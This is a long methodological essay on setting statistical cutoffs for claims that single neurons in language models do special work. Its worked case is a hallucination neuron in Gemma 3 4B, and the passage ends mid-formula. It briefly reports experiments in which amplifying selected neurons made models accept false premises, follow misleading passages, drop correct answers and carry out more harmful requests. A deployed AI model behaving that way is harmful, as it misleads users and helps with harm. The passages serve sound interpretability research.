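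A claim that a neuron can serve as an everyday alarm for wrong answers must meet an even higher cutoff. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the neuron should flag half of them, while half the answers it flags should be wrong. Flagging half the wrong answers requires a threshold at their mean activation. For half the flags to be correct, the neuron can flag only 2.6% of right answers, which requires a threshold 1.94 standard deviations above the right answers' mean. The two means must therefore be 1.94 standard deviations apart, which is a d of 1.94.

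Much smaller values are enough if the claim is only that a neuron contributes to a detector. In a replication of the hallucination-neuron work, Nguyen found 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B that together classified 76.5% of held-out answers correctly. If the 38 were independent and equally strong, each would need a d of only 0.23 to reach that accuracy, well below a cutoff of 0.5. A claim that the model uses a neuron doesn't imply any particular d, because a neuron can affect the answers without separating them.

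A cutoff worked out this way should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. With 1,000 examples per class, a neuron needs a measured d of about 1.45 for its whole 95% interval to lie above 1.35. If the activations are far from bell-shaped, the researcher should skip the conversion and set the cutoff directly on held-out accuracy or precision.

### The largest d in a scan of noise

The accuracy calculation treats the neuron as if it were the only one measured. Suppose instead that a researcher scans all 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, that none of them carries any information about the labels, and that they are independent of one another. With n examples in each class, each measured d varies around zero with a standard error of √(2/n), which is what the formula in the last section gives when d is zero. Dividing d by that standard error gives a value z that follows a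 standard bell curve. The chance that z is more than t away from zero, in either direction, is 2(1 − Φ(t)), so among m neurons we expect

m × 2(1 − Φ(t))

to lie beyond t. For m = 348,160, this equals 1 when t is 4.68. The largest |z| is sometimes well above that point and seldom far below it, so its average is a little higher, about 4.8. Multiplying by the standard error turns it back into a d:

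largest |d| ≈ 4.8 × √(2/n)

To limit false positives from noise to 5% of scans, the cutoff t must be high enough that all m neurons have a 95% chance of staying within ±t. That chance is [1 − 2(1 − Φ(t))]^m, which reaches 95% at t = 5.26.

| Examples per class | Average largest d from noise, either sign | Exceeded in 5% of scans | 5% cutoff for one neuron named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
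| 200 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 390 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

With 50 examples per class, the best neuron in a scan of pure noise typically has an effect that is large by Cohen's standards. The true figure is just over 1.0, slightly larger than the table gives, because the standard deviation is estimated from few examples. More than 4,000 neurons would pass a cutoff of 0.5, but with 1,000 examples per class, essentially none would.

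The multiplier grows slowly with the number of neurons, from 4.0 for a single layer of 10,240 neurons to 4.8 for the whole model and 5.4 for ten million neurons. Multiple testing still requires a considerably larger sample. Altoè and colleagues calculate that a study of one measure needs 252 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.25. The same calculation with a multiplier of 5.26 gives about 1,200 examples per class.

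Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the noise maximum because the same examples produce chance separation in both a neuron and its near-copy. If the 348,160 neurons behaved like a tenth as many independent ones, the multiplier would fall from 4.8 to 4.3. A cutoff of 5.26 standard errors is stricter than necessary for correlated neurons, but it remains valid under any pattern of correlation because the chance that at least one neuron passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

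In these formulas, n is the number of independent examples. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions per class, with ten answers to each, and enters all 1,000 answers separately. If the activations for answers to the same question correlate at ρ, the data are equivalent to about 1,000/(1 + 9ρ) independent examples. With ρ = 0.5, that is 182, and the noise maximum is 0.50. If the ten answers to a question always give the same activation, the noise maximum is 0.68. A researcher who used n = 1,000 would expect a noise maximum of 0.21 and would mistake thousands of neurons that separate the classes by chance for discoveries.

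### Measuring the winner again

Even a neuron that really does separate the classes will have an inflated d if the researcher chose it for its high d. The highest-scoring neuron usually has both a large true effect and sampling error that raised its score.

Suppose the true values of d across the model follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scan uses 100 examples per class. The variance of the true values is 0.01 and sampling error adds 0.02, so the measured values have a standard deviation of √0.03, or 0.17. The largest will be about 4.8 times that, or 0.83. Only a third of the variance comes from true differences between neurons, so the neuron with the largest measured value has a true d of about 0.28 on average, a third of what was measured. With 1,000 examples per class, the largest measured value would be 0.53 and that neuron's true d about 0.44. Psychologists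 have seen effects shrink in much the same way. Altoè and colleagues cite a large replication project that found an average effect of 0.197, compared with 0.403 in the original studies.

Measuring the chosen neuron again on held-out data solves this problem. Luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second, so the new d is right on average. Because only one neuron is being tested, the noise cutoff with 1,000 examples per class also drops from 0.24 to 0.09. A researcher who tests 20 candidates on the held-out data and reports the best one is selecting again, though much less severely, and needs a cutoff of 0.14. The data has to be split by question. If answers to the same question appear in both parts, a neuron that happened to respond to that question's topic can have an inflated d in both.

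Choosing a neuron by its weight in a probe also inflates its d on the training examples, because the weight depends on how well the neuron separated those examples. However, the formula for the largest d among 348,160 neurons no longer gives the size of the inflation.

### Shuffled labels and random networks

The formulas assume bell curves and require a guess about the effect of correlation. A researcher can avoid both by generating the noise directly. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had used the standard analysis of the time without correcting for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research can produce similar false discoveries and proposes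 running the entire analysis on versions of the system in which the claimed mechanism can't exist.

The version that needs the least compute shuffles the labels and reuses the stored activations, so the model doesn't have to run again. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes d for every neuron and records only the largest |d|. A few hundred shuffles show how large this maximum gets when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Shuffling preserves near-copies among the neurons and long tails in their activations, so the method needs no assumptions about either. All answers to the same question must share a label after each shuffle, or the simulated noise will be too small.

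*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. Adding 1 above and below keeps the false-positive rate at or under its stated level for any B. With 20 shuffles the smallest possible p is 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reach 5%, but only if no shuffle does as well as the real labels.

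Shuffling tests whether the separation is luck, but not whether it comes from anything the model learned. To test that, the paper compares the trained model with copies whose weights are random. Probes trained to classify the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, did far better than guessing at every layer. Yet at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly weighted copies of BERT. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own pattern of activations, which lets a probe learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

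The choice of what to randomise changes what the comparison tests. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word representations that enter the network already accounted for about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the input, and the trained layers added a modest amount. A comparison with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

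To apply this to a hallucination neuron, the researcher would feed the trained model's answers to randomly weighted copies, which can't answer questions themselves, and keep the original labels. If wrong answers tend to be longer or to contain rarer words, some neurons in the random copies will separate them too. A neuron's position means nothing in a random network, so the researcher has to compare the largest values of |d|, or the whole distributions. A neuron in the trained model whose |d| is no larger than the largest in a random network may still carry information about the answers, but so far there is no reason to credit training for that.

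### What other units in the model reach

A neuron can pass every noise test and still be ordinary. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons behind five personality traits in two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each trait, they gave each model 1,000 prompts describing a person high in the trait and 1,000 describing a person low in it, each followed by a question. The table gives, for one layer of each model, the share of neurons that separated high from low openness.

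| Absolute d above | Llama, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 67.0% |
| 0.8 | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| 1.0 | 30.4% | 38.5% |

About half the neurons in the Qwen layer have a "large" effect. Openness had the highest shares of the five traits, but even for the lowest, agreeableness, 21.4% of the neurons in the Llama layer were above 0.8.

Noise can't explain these figures. With 1,000 independent prompts per class, the largest |d| among the 14,336 neurons in the Llama layer would be about 0.18 by chance. The prompts weren't fully independent, because Zheng and colleagues used a pool of only 80 personality descriptions for each direction, repeating each about 12 times. But even with n = 80, the largest |d| expected by chance would be about 0.65.

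The experimental design is a likelier explanation. The prompt has the model immerse itself in the persona, so the two classes differ by a paragraph of instructions, and any neuron that responds to some difference in their wording can separate them. Zheng and colleagues also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the same in every prompt. This removes one of the main sources of variation within a class. A strong contrast with a small standard deviation should give large values of d for nearly every neuron.

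The three Llama shares fit a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.96. On that curve, the typical neuron has a |d| of 0.65, almost twice the average effect in psychology. If the tails follow the same curve, a neuron would need a |d| of about 2.5 to be in the top 1%.

So many neurons had a d above 0.8 that the cutoff had little effect on which ones were selected. Zheng and colleagues also required a neuron to be in the top 0.5% for the raw difference in means, and even in the noisiest cases they plotted, a cutoff of 0.8 removed only 1 to 4% of the neurons that met this requirement. They lowered the cutoff to 0.3 for Qwen because, they said, its activation differences were generally weaker, but for all five traits a larger share of neurons passed 0.8 in the Qwen layer than in the Llama layer. Passing both tests also did not make the neurons specific to personality.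 Pushing the selected Llama neurons towards the high or low end of a trait changed the model's apparent personality, but it also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from a baseline of 75%, by an average of 10 percentage points for the high end and 5 for the low end.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, used a stricter cutoff but applied it more loosely. They compared activations on harmful requests and harmless questions, and called a neuron a safety neuron if its d was above 1.0, a value they set "empirically". They give the number of requests per class only as N, so readers can't tell whether noise alone could reach the cutoff. In a scan the size of Gemma's, noise would produce a d of about 1.0 somewhere if N were 50, but would fall far short of that if N were 1,000.

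A neuron could also qualify without passing the d cutoff if its difference in means was more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer. Liang and colleagues added d because a single extreme example can produce a large difference in means. But since either test was enough, a neuron with one such example could still qualify. Whether or not a layer contains a signal, about 2.3% of its neurons will pass the test on means if the differences follow a bell curve.

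The neurons selected with a cutoff of d = 1.0 had some influence, but they were not a uniquely important set. Amplifying them reduced harmful responses in several languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, editing their weights lowered the share of successful attacks from 28.3% to 17.5%. When Liang and colleagues applied the same edit to neurons picked by another team's probe method, the share fell to 14.9%.

A researcher can also keep a top percentage of ranked neurons instead of using a fixed cutoff value. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined whether tasks of the same kind, such as arithmetic or judging emotions, rely on the same neurons. They ranked neurons by an attribution score, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two versions of a problem by an estimate of how strongly the model's answer depends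 on that neuron. For each of 46 tasks, they kept the top 0.1%. On average, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Since 0.1% is as arbitrary as 0.8, they repeated the analysis at other percentages. The ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap was 5.4 for the top 0.05% of neurons, 2.1 for the top 1% and 1.4 for the top 5%. The ratio falls partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained significant at every percentage, so the conclusion that tasks in the same domain share neurons doesn't depend on the cutoff. But a paper that reported only the top 0.05% would have made the neurons seem much more specialised than one that reported only the top 5%.

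Unlike a fixed d, a percentage cutoff adapts to the model and the contrast, but some neurons will always be in the top 0.1%, even if none has a special function. Han and colleagues therefore ran their analysis on GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and the separation between kinds of reasoning disappeared. A neuron's rank also depends on the data. Cavus and colleagues found no neuron that their probes selected on all three question sets, so a neuron's place in the top 0.1% on trivia is little evidence of its rank on medical questions.

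### Combining the four

The claim, the noise and the other units each give a minimum, and a special-unit claim has to clear all of them. A workable order is:

1. State what the neuron is supposed to do and calculate the d that this implies.
2. Count the independent questions and compute the noise cutoff for that number. If it isn't well below the value from step 1, collect more questions.
3. Split the data by question and scan every neuron on one part. Find the |d| that marks the top 0.1%, or whatever share the word "special" is meant to cover, and the largest |d| under shuffled labels and in random networks.
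4. Take the highest of these values as the cutoff, record it, and only then measure the chosen neuron on the held-out part. The neuron passes if the whole 95% interval for its d lies beyond the cutoff.

A conventional cutoff is appropriate only when the claim is too vague to imply an accuracy, such as the claim that a neuron "differs noticeably" between classes. In that case, 0.5 is a reasonable default for step 1, if it is reported as a default.

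Suppose K is claimed to detect wrong answers with 75% accuracy, which implies a d of 1.35, and that there are 1,000 questions per class for the scan and another 1,000 held out. The noise cutoff is 0.24 in the scan and 0.09 on the held-out part. Suppose also that the top 0.1% of neurons, about 350 of them, have a |d| above 0.9, and that the best neuron in the random networks reaches 0.6. The cutoff is then 1.35, the largest of these values. The first version of K has a d of 0.20 on the held-out part, which shows only that its activation differs between the classes. The second version passes, with a d of 2.0 and an interval from 1.89 to 2.11.

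For the weaker claim that K is among the strongest neurons in the model, the cutoff would be 0.9, and about 350 neurons would have met it in the scan. The claim that K is the strongest of all requires a comparison with the runner-up on the held-out questions, with an interval for the difference between their values of d, because no cutoff, however high, can show that K ranks first. If the runner-up is K's near-copy M, that interval will almost certainly include zero.

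## Fixing the cutoff before the result is known

A researcher who measures K first and picks the cutoff afterwards can always make K pass. A researcher who fixes only the cutoff in advance can still try several analyses and report the most favourable. Suppose a neuron's true d is 0.40 on every set of questions, the cutoff is 0.5, and each set has 100 wrong and 100 right answers. Sampling error will push the measured d above 0.5 on about 24% of such sets, so a researcher who tries five sets and reports the best one has a 75% chance of a pass. The researcher can also choose the token at which to read the activation, how to label doubtful answers, and whether to report d or AUC. Three question sets, three token positions, two labelling rules and two statistics make 36 analyses. These overlap, so they are not 36 independent chances, but each adds some chance of a pass.

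Researchers can do all of this in good faith. Someone who finds a low d at the last token can think of good reasons to average over the whole answer instead, but would not have looked for those reasons if the d had been high. In a 2011 psychology paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that interpretability researchers add more of them when they judge pictures of a network's behaviour by eye.

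### How far a conclusion can move

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how such choices affect the search for circuits of components in GPT-2 small. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric for judging a circuit and the rule for its size. Every option came from published software, and the combinations produced 18,480 analyses.

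One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers dominated and how many components were involved. Two of these statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a few components, mostly in late layers. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have defended either statement.

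Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. All the remaining disagreement came from circuits with fewer than 5,000 connections. Random circuits of matching sizes flipped more often, 38.2% of the time, so the searches did find something. These results come from one model and one task, and a claim about one neuron involves fewer choices than a claim about a circuit, so there is no reason to expect the same 73% for neurons.

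Committing to an analysis in advance stops a researcher from choosing among results, but other analyses may still give different answers. Two careful teams could each have registered a different one of Mahale's combinations and honestly reported opposite layers. When several analyses are equally defensible and quick to run, the plan can name all of them and state how many must agree. Mahale's loosest standard was 80% agreement, and the most common statement reached about 40%.

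### A record that outsiders can check

A cutoff is pre-specified if researchers fixed it before computing the result. It is pre-registered if a dated record also lets outsiders check that they did. *Neuron 4288* says a cutoff of 0.5 was set in advance but includes no dated record, so readers have to trust the author that the cutoff came first.

Many papers use "pre-registered" for a record that falls short of registration with a third party. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the word refers to a file in the project's own repository, with a time stamp and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered, so once it is public, readers can confirm that nobody has edited the file since. But a hash carries no date, and anyone can set back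 a computer's clock or change the dates in a version history. The paper acknowledges that its records are local and not held by a third-party registry, which would supply an independent date.

Even a reliable date is weaker evidence in interpretability than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, so a plan registered before the first patient enrols clearly came before the results. But a researcher can compute a neuron's activations on 2,000 answers in minutes, look at them, and register the plan that afternoon. The best protection is to test on data that did not exist when the plan was recorded, or that someone else was holding. Sealing part of the data gives weaker protection. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers kept the test rows sealed until they had frozen the plan, and the analysis program halts if any script no longer matches its recorded hash.

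### What the record contains

A record is useful only if the claim in it can be refuted. Leavitt and Morcos show this by refining a hypothesis in steps. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function cannot be refuted, because "foundation" is undefined. The prediction that such neurons exist can be refuted, but finding some would mean little without knowing how many to expect by chance. In the final version, they predict that ablating a neuron selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity, and they compare this effect with that of removing a pattern spread across many neurons. Similarly, "K alone sorts answers with 75% accuracy" is much easier to refute than "K is involved in hallucination," which is consistent with almost any result.

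Here is a short registration for K, with the cutoff of 1.35 from the last section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | K's activation alone sorts wrong answers from right ones with at least 75% balanced accuracy. |
| Unit | K, the neuron with the highest d in the scan. Expected direction: higher on wrong answers. |
| Data | Answers to questions that were not in the scan. Nobody has read K's activation on them. |
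| Activation | K's average over the tokens that state the answer, one answer per question, untransformed. |
| Statistic | Cohen's d, with a 95% bootstrap interval that resamples questions. |
| Cutoff | 1.35. |
| Sample size | 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, with no later additions. |
| Combining tests | Test 1 uses all the answers. Test 2 uses at least 500 pairs of wrong and right answers of equal length. The claim needs both. |
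| Check on the set-up | A probe on all neurons, trained on the scan data, must reach an AUC of 0.60 on these answers. |
| Pass: both intervals lie above 1.35 | "K alone sorts these answers with at least 75% accuracy. We have not tested whether the model uses K." |
| Fail: either interval lies below 1.35 | "K alone does not reach 75% accuracy on these answers", followed by both values of d and their intervals. |
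| Unclear: any other readable result | "These data do not settle whether K reaches 75%." |
| Unreadable: the check fails, or there are too few pairs | No verdict on K. |

The cutoff assumes that activations are roughly bell-shaped, and the researcher can check this on the scan data before freezing the record. In test 1, a measured d between about 1.25 and 1.45 would leave the result unclear. Test 2 would detect a neuron that responds only to answer length.

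Researchers often don't decide in advance how they will word the claim for each outcome. They can then replace a failed claim that K detects wrong answers with a claim that K is "associated with" them, and report that as a success. The protocol in *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) includes a claim template for every outcome, archived before the measurements, and forbids lowering a threshold afterwards. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible direction of the result.

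### Combining several tests

Suppose a researcher runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing on noise alone. If one pass is enough to accept the claim, a false claim will be accepted 26% of the time. If all six passes are required, a false claim will almost never be accepted, but a true claim that passes each test 80% of the time will also be accepted only 26% of the time. A researcher who chooses between these rules after seeing the scores is effectively choosing the result. Requiring "most of the evidence" is too vague to prevent this unless the researcher records how many tests that means. d and AUC should count as one test if one can be derived from the other.

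If a claim has several parts, as K's does, every part must pass its test, and no correction for multiple testing is needed. If passing any one of several tests would count as a success, the tests need a stricter standard. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold. With four tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, the third below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that test and all those after it fail.

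In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used Holm's method to study language models that grade other models' output. They measured how much less often a grader agreed with itself when they reworded its instructions than when they repeated them unchanged. On each of four tasks, they tested whether the average loss of agreement exceeded 0.02, or two percentage points. The p-values were 0.0008 for rating a summary's coherence, 0.0076 for judging factual accuracy, 0.0416 for choosing the preferred response and 0.1055 for choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence and factual accuracy passed. Preference would have passed as a single test, but Holm's method required the third-smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.025.

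### What studies in 2026 committed to

The set-up check in K's registration follows an experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of sorting small pieces of a network into groups that work together. Fisher cosine, the registered favourite, groups pieces by their estimated effects on the output. Coactivation, the main alternative, groups pieces that matter on the same inputs. Before the main run, Mayner declared that a baseline would count as working only if it distinguished same-group pairs from other pairs with an AUC of at least 0.60.

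On 20 published networks with known groups, coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.997) while Fisher did no better than chance, so Mayner reported the prediction as refuted. On 27 artificial test cases, Fisher recovered part of the grouping and coactivation none. Mayner could have reported this as a success for Fisher, but did not count it as a win over a working baseline because coactivation's AUC there was only 0.474. Mayner gave no verdict on a third comparison, on a language model, because the plan called for splitting the data by document and the dataset did not record which document each passage came from. Mayner committed a new protocol before computing any test results and reported its result as the answer to a different question.

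Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that holonomy in Gemma 2 2B would be greater on planes spanned by two active learned features than on planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one. Holonomy is the rotation that a set of directions picks up when carried around a small loop, so it measures how curved a space is. Richards registered 25%, or 0.223 on a log scale, as the smallest difference that would matter. An interval entirely above 0.223 would corroborate the prediction, one entirely below 0.223 would falsify it, and one that included 0.223 would be inconclusive.

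The result was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy. This clearly refutes the prediction. Richards also describes the reduction as material, but the registered rule covered only the predicted direction. If the same rule were applied to reductions, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval, from a 14% to a 36% reduction, includes the reversed cutoff of −0.223, a 20% reduction. A record for a neuron should therefore state how a large difference in the wrong direction will be interpreted.

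In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small models that learn during training to follow a girl's name with "she" and then lose the rule. They reported the outcomes of all 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They had also named seven results that would count against their hypotheses, and two of these occurred. In one experiment, they edited the training text to contradict the rule. At a middle strength, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted, but the edit also damaged two unrelated abilities in two of those runs, so they left the prediction unscored. All three scoreable predictions about destroying the rule passed, but only three of six about restoring it did.

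Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first grader's results, and they call it "declared" rather than pre-registered. The average loss on coherence was 0.181, nine times the threshold, so no reasonable choice would have changed that verdict. Judging by the reported means and standard errors, a threshold of 0.01 would have let preference pass, and one of 0.03 would have made factual accuracy fail. Those two verdicts therefore deserve less weight than they would if the threshold had been pre-registered.

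### Registered tests that cannot fail

Fixing a cutoff in advance does not improve a poorly chosen test. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical cutoffs before analysing a tiny network that tracks brackets. The cutoffs were for comparing the network with an explicit description of how it works. Three covered the network's weights and the effects of changing its parts, and the network met all three easily. But McCann had built the description from the trained network itself, so the weights matched by definition.

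The other two bars required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing a component. McCann's original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. The replacement method's predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so the correlation had to be close to 1 and the test could no longer fail, even though the bar was unchanged. McCann labels all three passes trivial. In a test that could fail, McCann used one network to predict effects in separately trained copies, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

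Researchers can find such problems before they freeze a plan by running the test on cases with known answers. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) needed a cutoff for deciding whether a language model had computed an intermediate value or only mixed its inputs. Merin simulated 420 datasets with mixing but no computation, multiplied the highest score, 0.19, by 1.5, and rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 new simulations reached that cutoff, and the test did give a positive result in two models that were about to write the computed value. Many cutoffs are not based on such tests. Cavus and colleagues describe theirs, including the correlation of 0.7 for near-copies, as empirical guidelines and not principled bounds.

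### Near misses and equivalence tests

To pass McCann's cutoff, the network's output probabilities had to differ from the description's by less than 0.0001 on average, as measured by KL divergence. The result was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of changing the cutoff. A deliberately damaged copy of the network also failed, but it scored about a thousand times worse, a difference that the word "fail" alone would not have shown.

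The same problem arises with neurons. With 1,000 answers per class, a measured d of 0.45 falls below a cutoff of 0.5, but its confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.54. The true value may be above the cutoff and is almost certainly not zero. Reporting the interval beside the pass-or-fail result shows both.

A researcher who wants to claim that a neuron does not separate the classes needs an equivalence test. The researcher first names the smallest difference that would matter, say a d of 0.1, and then tests whether d is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval for d lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the true d is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about 1,700 answers per class. With 100 per class, the equivalence test can't succeed, because the interval extends at least 0.23 on either side of the estimate. K's first version has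 a 90% interval from 0.13 to 0.27, so it fails the equivalence test as well as the detector test.

Merin tested whether a model uses an intermediate value by replacing the part of the model's state that seemed to hold it with the same part from another problem. Merin counted the value as "used" only if the answer changed in at least 10 percentage points more cases than under a random replacement, and as "not used" only if the upper end of the interval was below 2 points. In one model the answer changed in 4% of cases, against 0.3% for random replacements, so Merin left the question unresolved. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise called their results "uninformative rather than null" for 36 of their 87 usable combinations of grader and task, where the estimate was smaller than the data could reliably detect.

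### Room to explore

Researchers have to look for a hallucination neuron before they can register a test of one. Exploration requires trying many datasets and statistics, and a rule against changing course would mostly produce careful tests of bad ideas. Researchers usually address this by exploring on one part of the data and confirming on another. Merin's first test for computed values failed on a case where the model had certainly computed the value. Merin looked for the reason, designed a new test, fixed its design, and then judged it only on new problems and a different model. Li and Sreedhar registered predictions about some training runs that they set aside and have never evaluated.

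Plans can also contain mistakes. Before collecting the main data, Richards discovered that the sample-size calculation had used activations from the wrong point in the model, and corrected it using only data reserved for pilot work. A dated amendment shows readers what changed and when. Mahale's log also records whether each change came before or after the affected result. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions of neurons, the researchers added outcomes to the plan without changing its rules and listed the analyses they had not registered.

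If K fails its test and the researcher then notices that it is highly active on wrong dates, K has still failed the test. The observation about dates may be more interesting, but it needs its own record and a new set of questions.

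## A worked case: the top-ranked hallucination neuron in Gemma 3 4B

Neuron 4288 in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B is a real neuron in much the same position as K. It had by far the largest weight in the probe that Hugo Nguyen trained in 2026 to replicate Gao and colleagues' work on hallucination neurons. Nguyen ran six tests of whether the probe's success depended on this neuron and concluded that the neuron failed them all. That conclusion is probably right, but some of the tests repeat each other, one arguably suggests that the probe does depend on the neuron, and none shows whether the model itself uses it.

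### How Gao and colleagues select neurons

Gao and colleagues have GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, mark the words that state the answer in each consistently right or wrong response. They then measure each neuron's share of its layer's output at each token with a ratio, CETT:

CETT = ‖z × w‖ / ‖h‖

Here z is the neuron's activation, w is its list of outgoing weights, h is the layer's total output, and double bars denote a vector's length. If the 10,240 neurons in a layer contributed equally and in unrelated directions, each would have a CETT of about 0.01.

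A length is never negative, so CETT discards the sign of the activation. An activation of −2 scores the same as an activation of 2, although the neuron's contributions to later layers point in opposite directions. Nguyen's probe also uses CETT, so the published d and AUC for neuron 4288 presumably describe this unsigned measure.

Each response provides two sets of values, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over all other tokens. Only the answer-token values from wrong responses count as positives, and all the others are negatives. Gao and colleagues use this labelling to exclude neurons that respond to any stated fact or to the general style of a response. But it also rewards the probe for distinguishing answer tokens from other tokens, so a neuron can get some of its weight without separating wrong answers from right ones.

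The strength of the L1 penalty determines how many neurons the probe keeps, and those with positive weights are the hallucination neurons. Researchers usually specify the penalty's inverse, C, so a larger C keeps more neurons. For each C they tried, Gao and colleagues added the probe's held-out accuracy to the model's own accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed, and they chose the C with the highest sum. This rule favours sets that the model can lose without getting worse at trivia, so suppressing the chosen set later is unlikely to cause a large drop in trivia accuracy.

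In Gemma 3 4B, the probe correctly classified 71% to 72% of answers to web questions, biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist. Probes on random neurons scored between 56% and 60%. Across six models and four sets of questions, the selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the probe was right 43.1% of the time, worse than guessing. The probes also worked on the base models, before any training to follow instructions, which suggests the signal arises during pre-training.

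To test for an effect on behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They counted how often a model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or carried out a harmful request. All four rates tended to rise as the factor increased, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell. In analysing the scaling, they assume that any single neuron makes up a negligible part of its layer's output, which is a reason to expect little effect from scaling one neuron.

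### Nguyen's replication

Nguyen started with 3,500 trivia questions, according to a methods page, *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*. Gemma 3 4B was consistently right or consistently wrong on 3,115 of them, and 2,997 remained after GPT-4o marked the answers. Nguyen trained the probe on 2,000 of these, balanced between right and wrong, and tested it on 780 others. The filtering favours confident, well-formed answers, according to the same page. The results are therefore weak evidence about questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

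With C set to 1.0, 38 neurons had positive weights. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, Nguyen's summary of the findings, gives an accuracy of 76.5% (95% interval 73.6% to 79.5%) and an AUC of 0.843 (0.815 to 0.870). The accuracy is only 0.4 points below the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues reported. When Nguyen used a larger test set that shared questions with the training set, accuracy was 77.7%, so the overlap inflated the score by only about one point.

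The behavioural effect replicated in part. Nguyen gave the model 1,000 questions, each with a misleading passage, and told it to rely on its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts. The model followed the passage 64.2% of the time when the 38 neurons were set to zero, about 66% when they were left unchanged and 70.5% when their activations were tripled. *Week 2*, a progress report, reports that tripling eight random sets of 38 neurons left the rate at about 66%. Only 138 of the 1,000 answers changed at any setting. Scaling the neurons also made the model accept more false premises.

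The result for harmful requests was weaker. Gao and colleagues had cut responses off at 256 tokens, and Nguyen found that this often ended them during an opening disclaimer, before any harmful content. When Nguyen allowed 5,000 tokens, the rate of harmful responses rose from 30.4% with the neurons' activations set to zero to 33.4% with them tripled, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

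These experiments support a causal claim about 38 neurons as a group. Neuron 4288 stood out within the group because its weight was 12.17, while the next largest, for neuron 8547 in layer 14, was 7.39.

### Why a large L1 weight is weak evidence

The probe multiplies each neuron's CETT by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds that an answer is wrong. The size of a weight depends on the neuron's usefulness, the other neurons available, and the units of measurement.

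Fitting the probe means choosing weights θ that minimise

error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

where λ is 1/C. A neuron's weight stays at zero as long as

|Σ x(y − p)| ≤ λ

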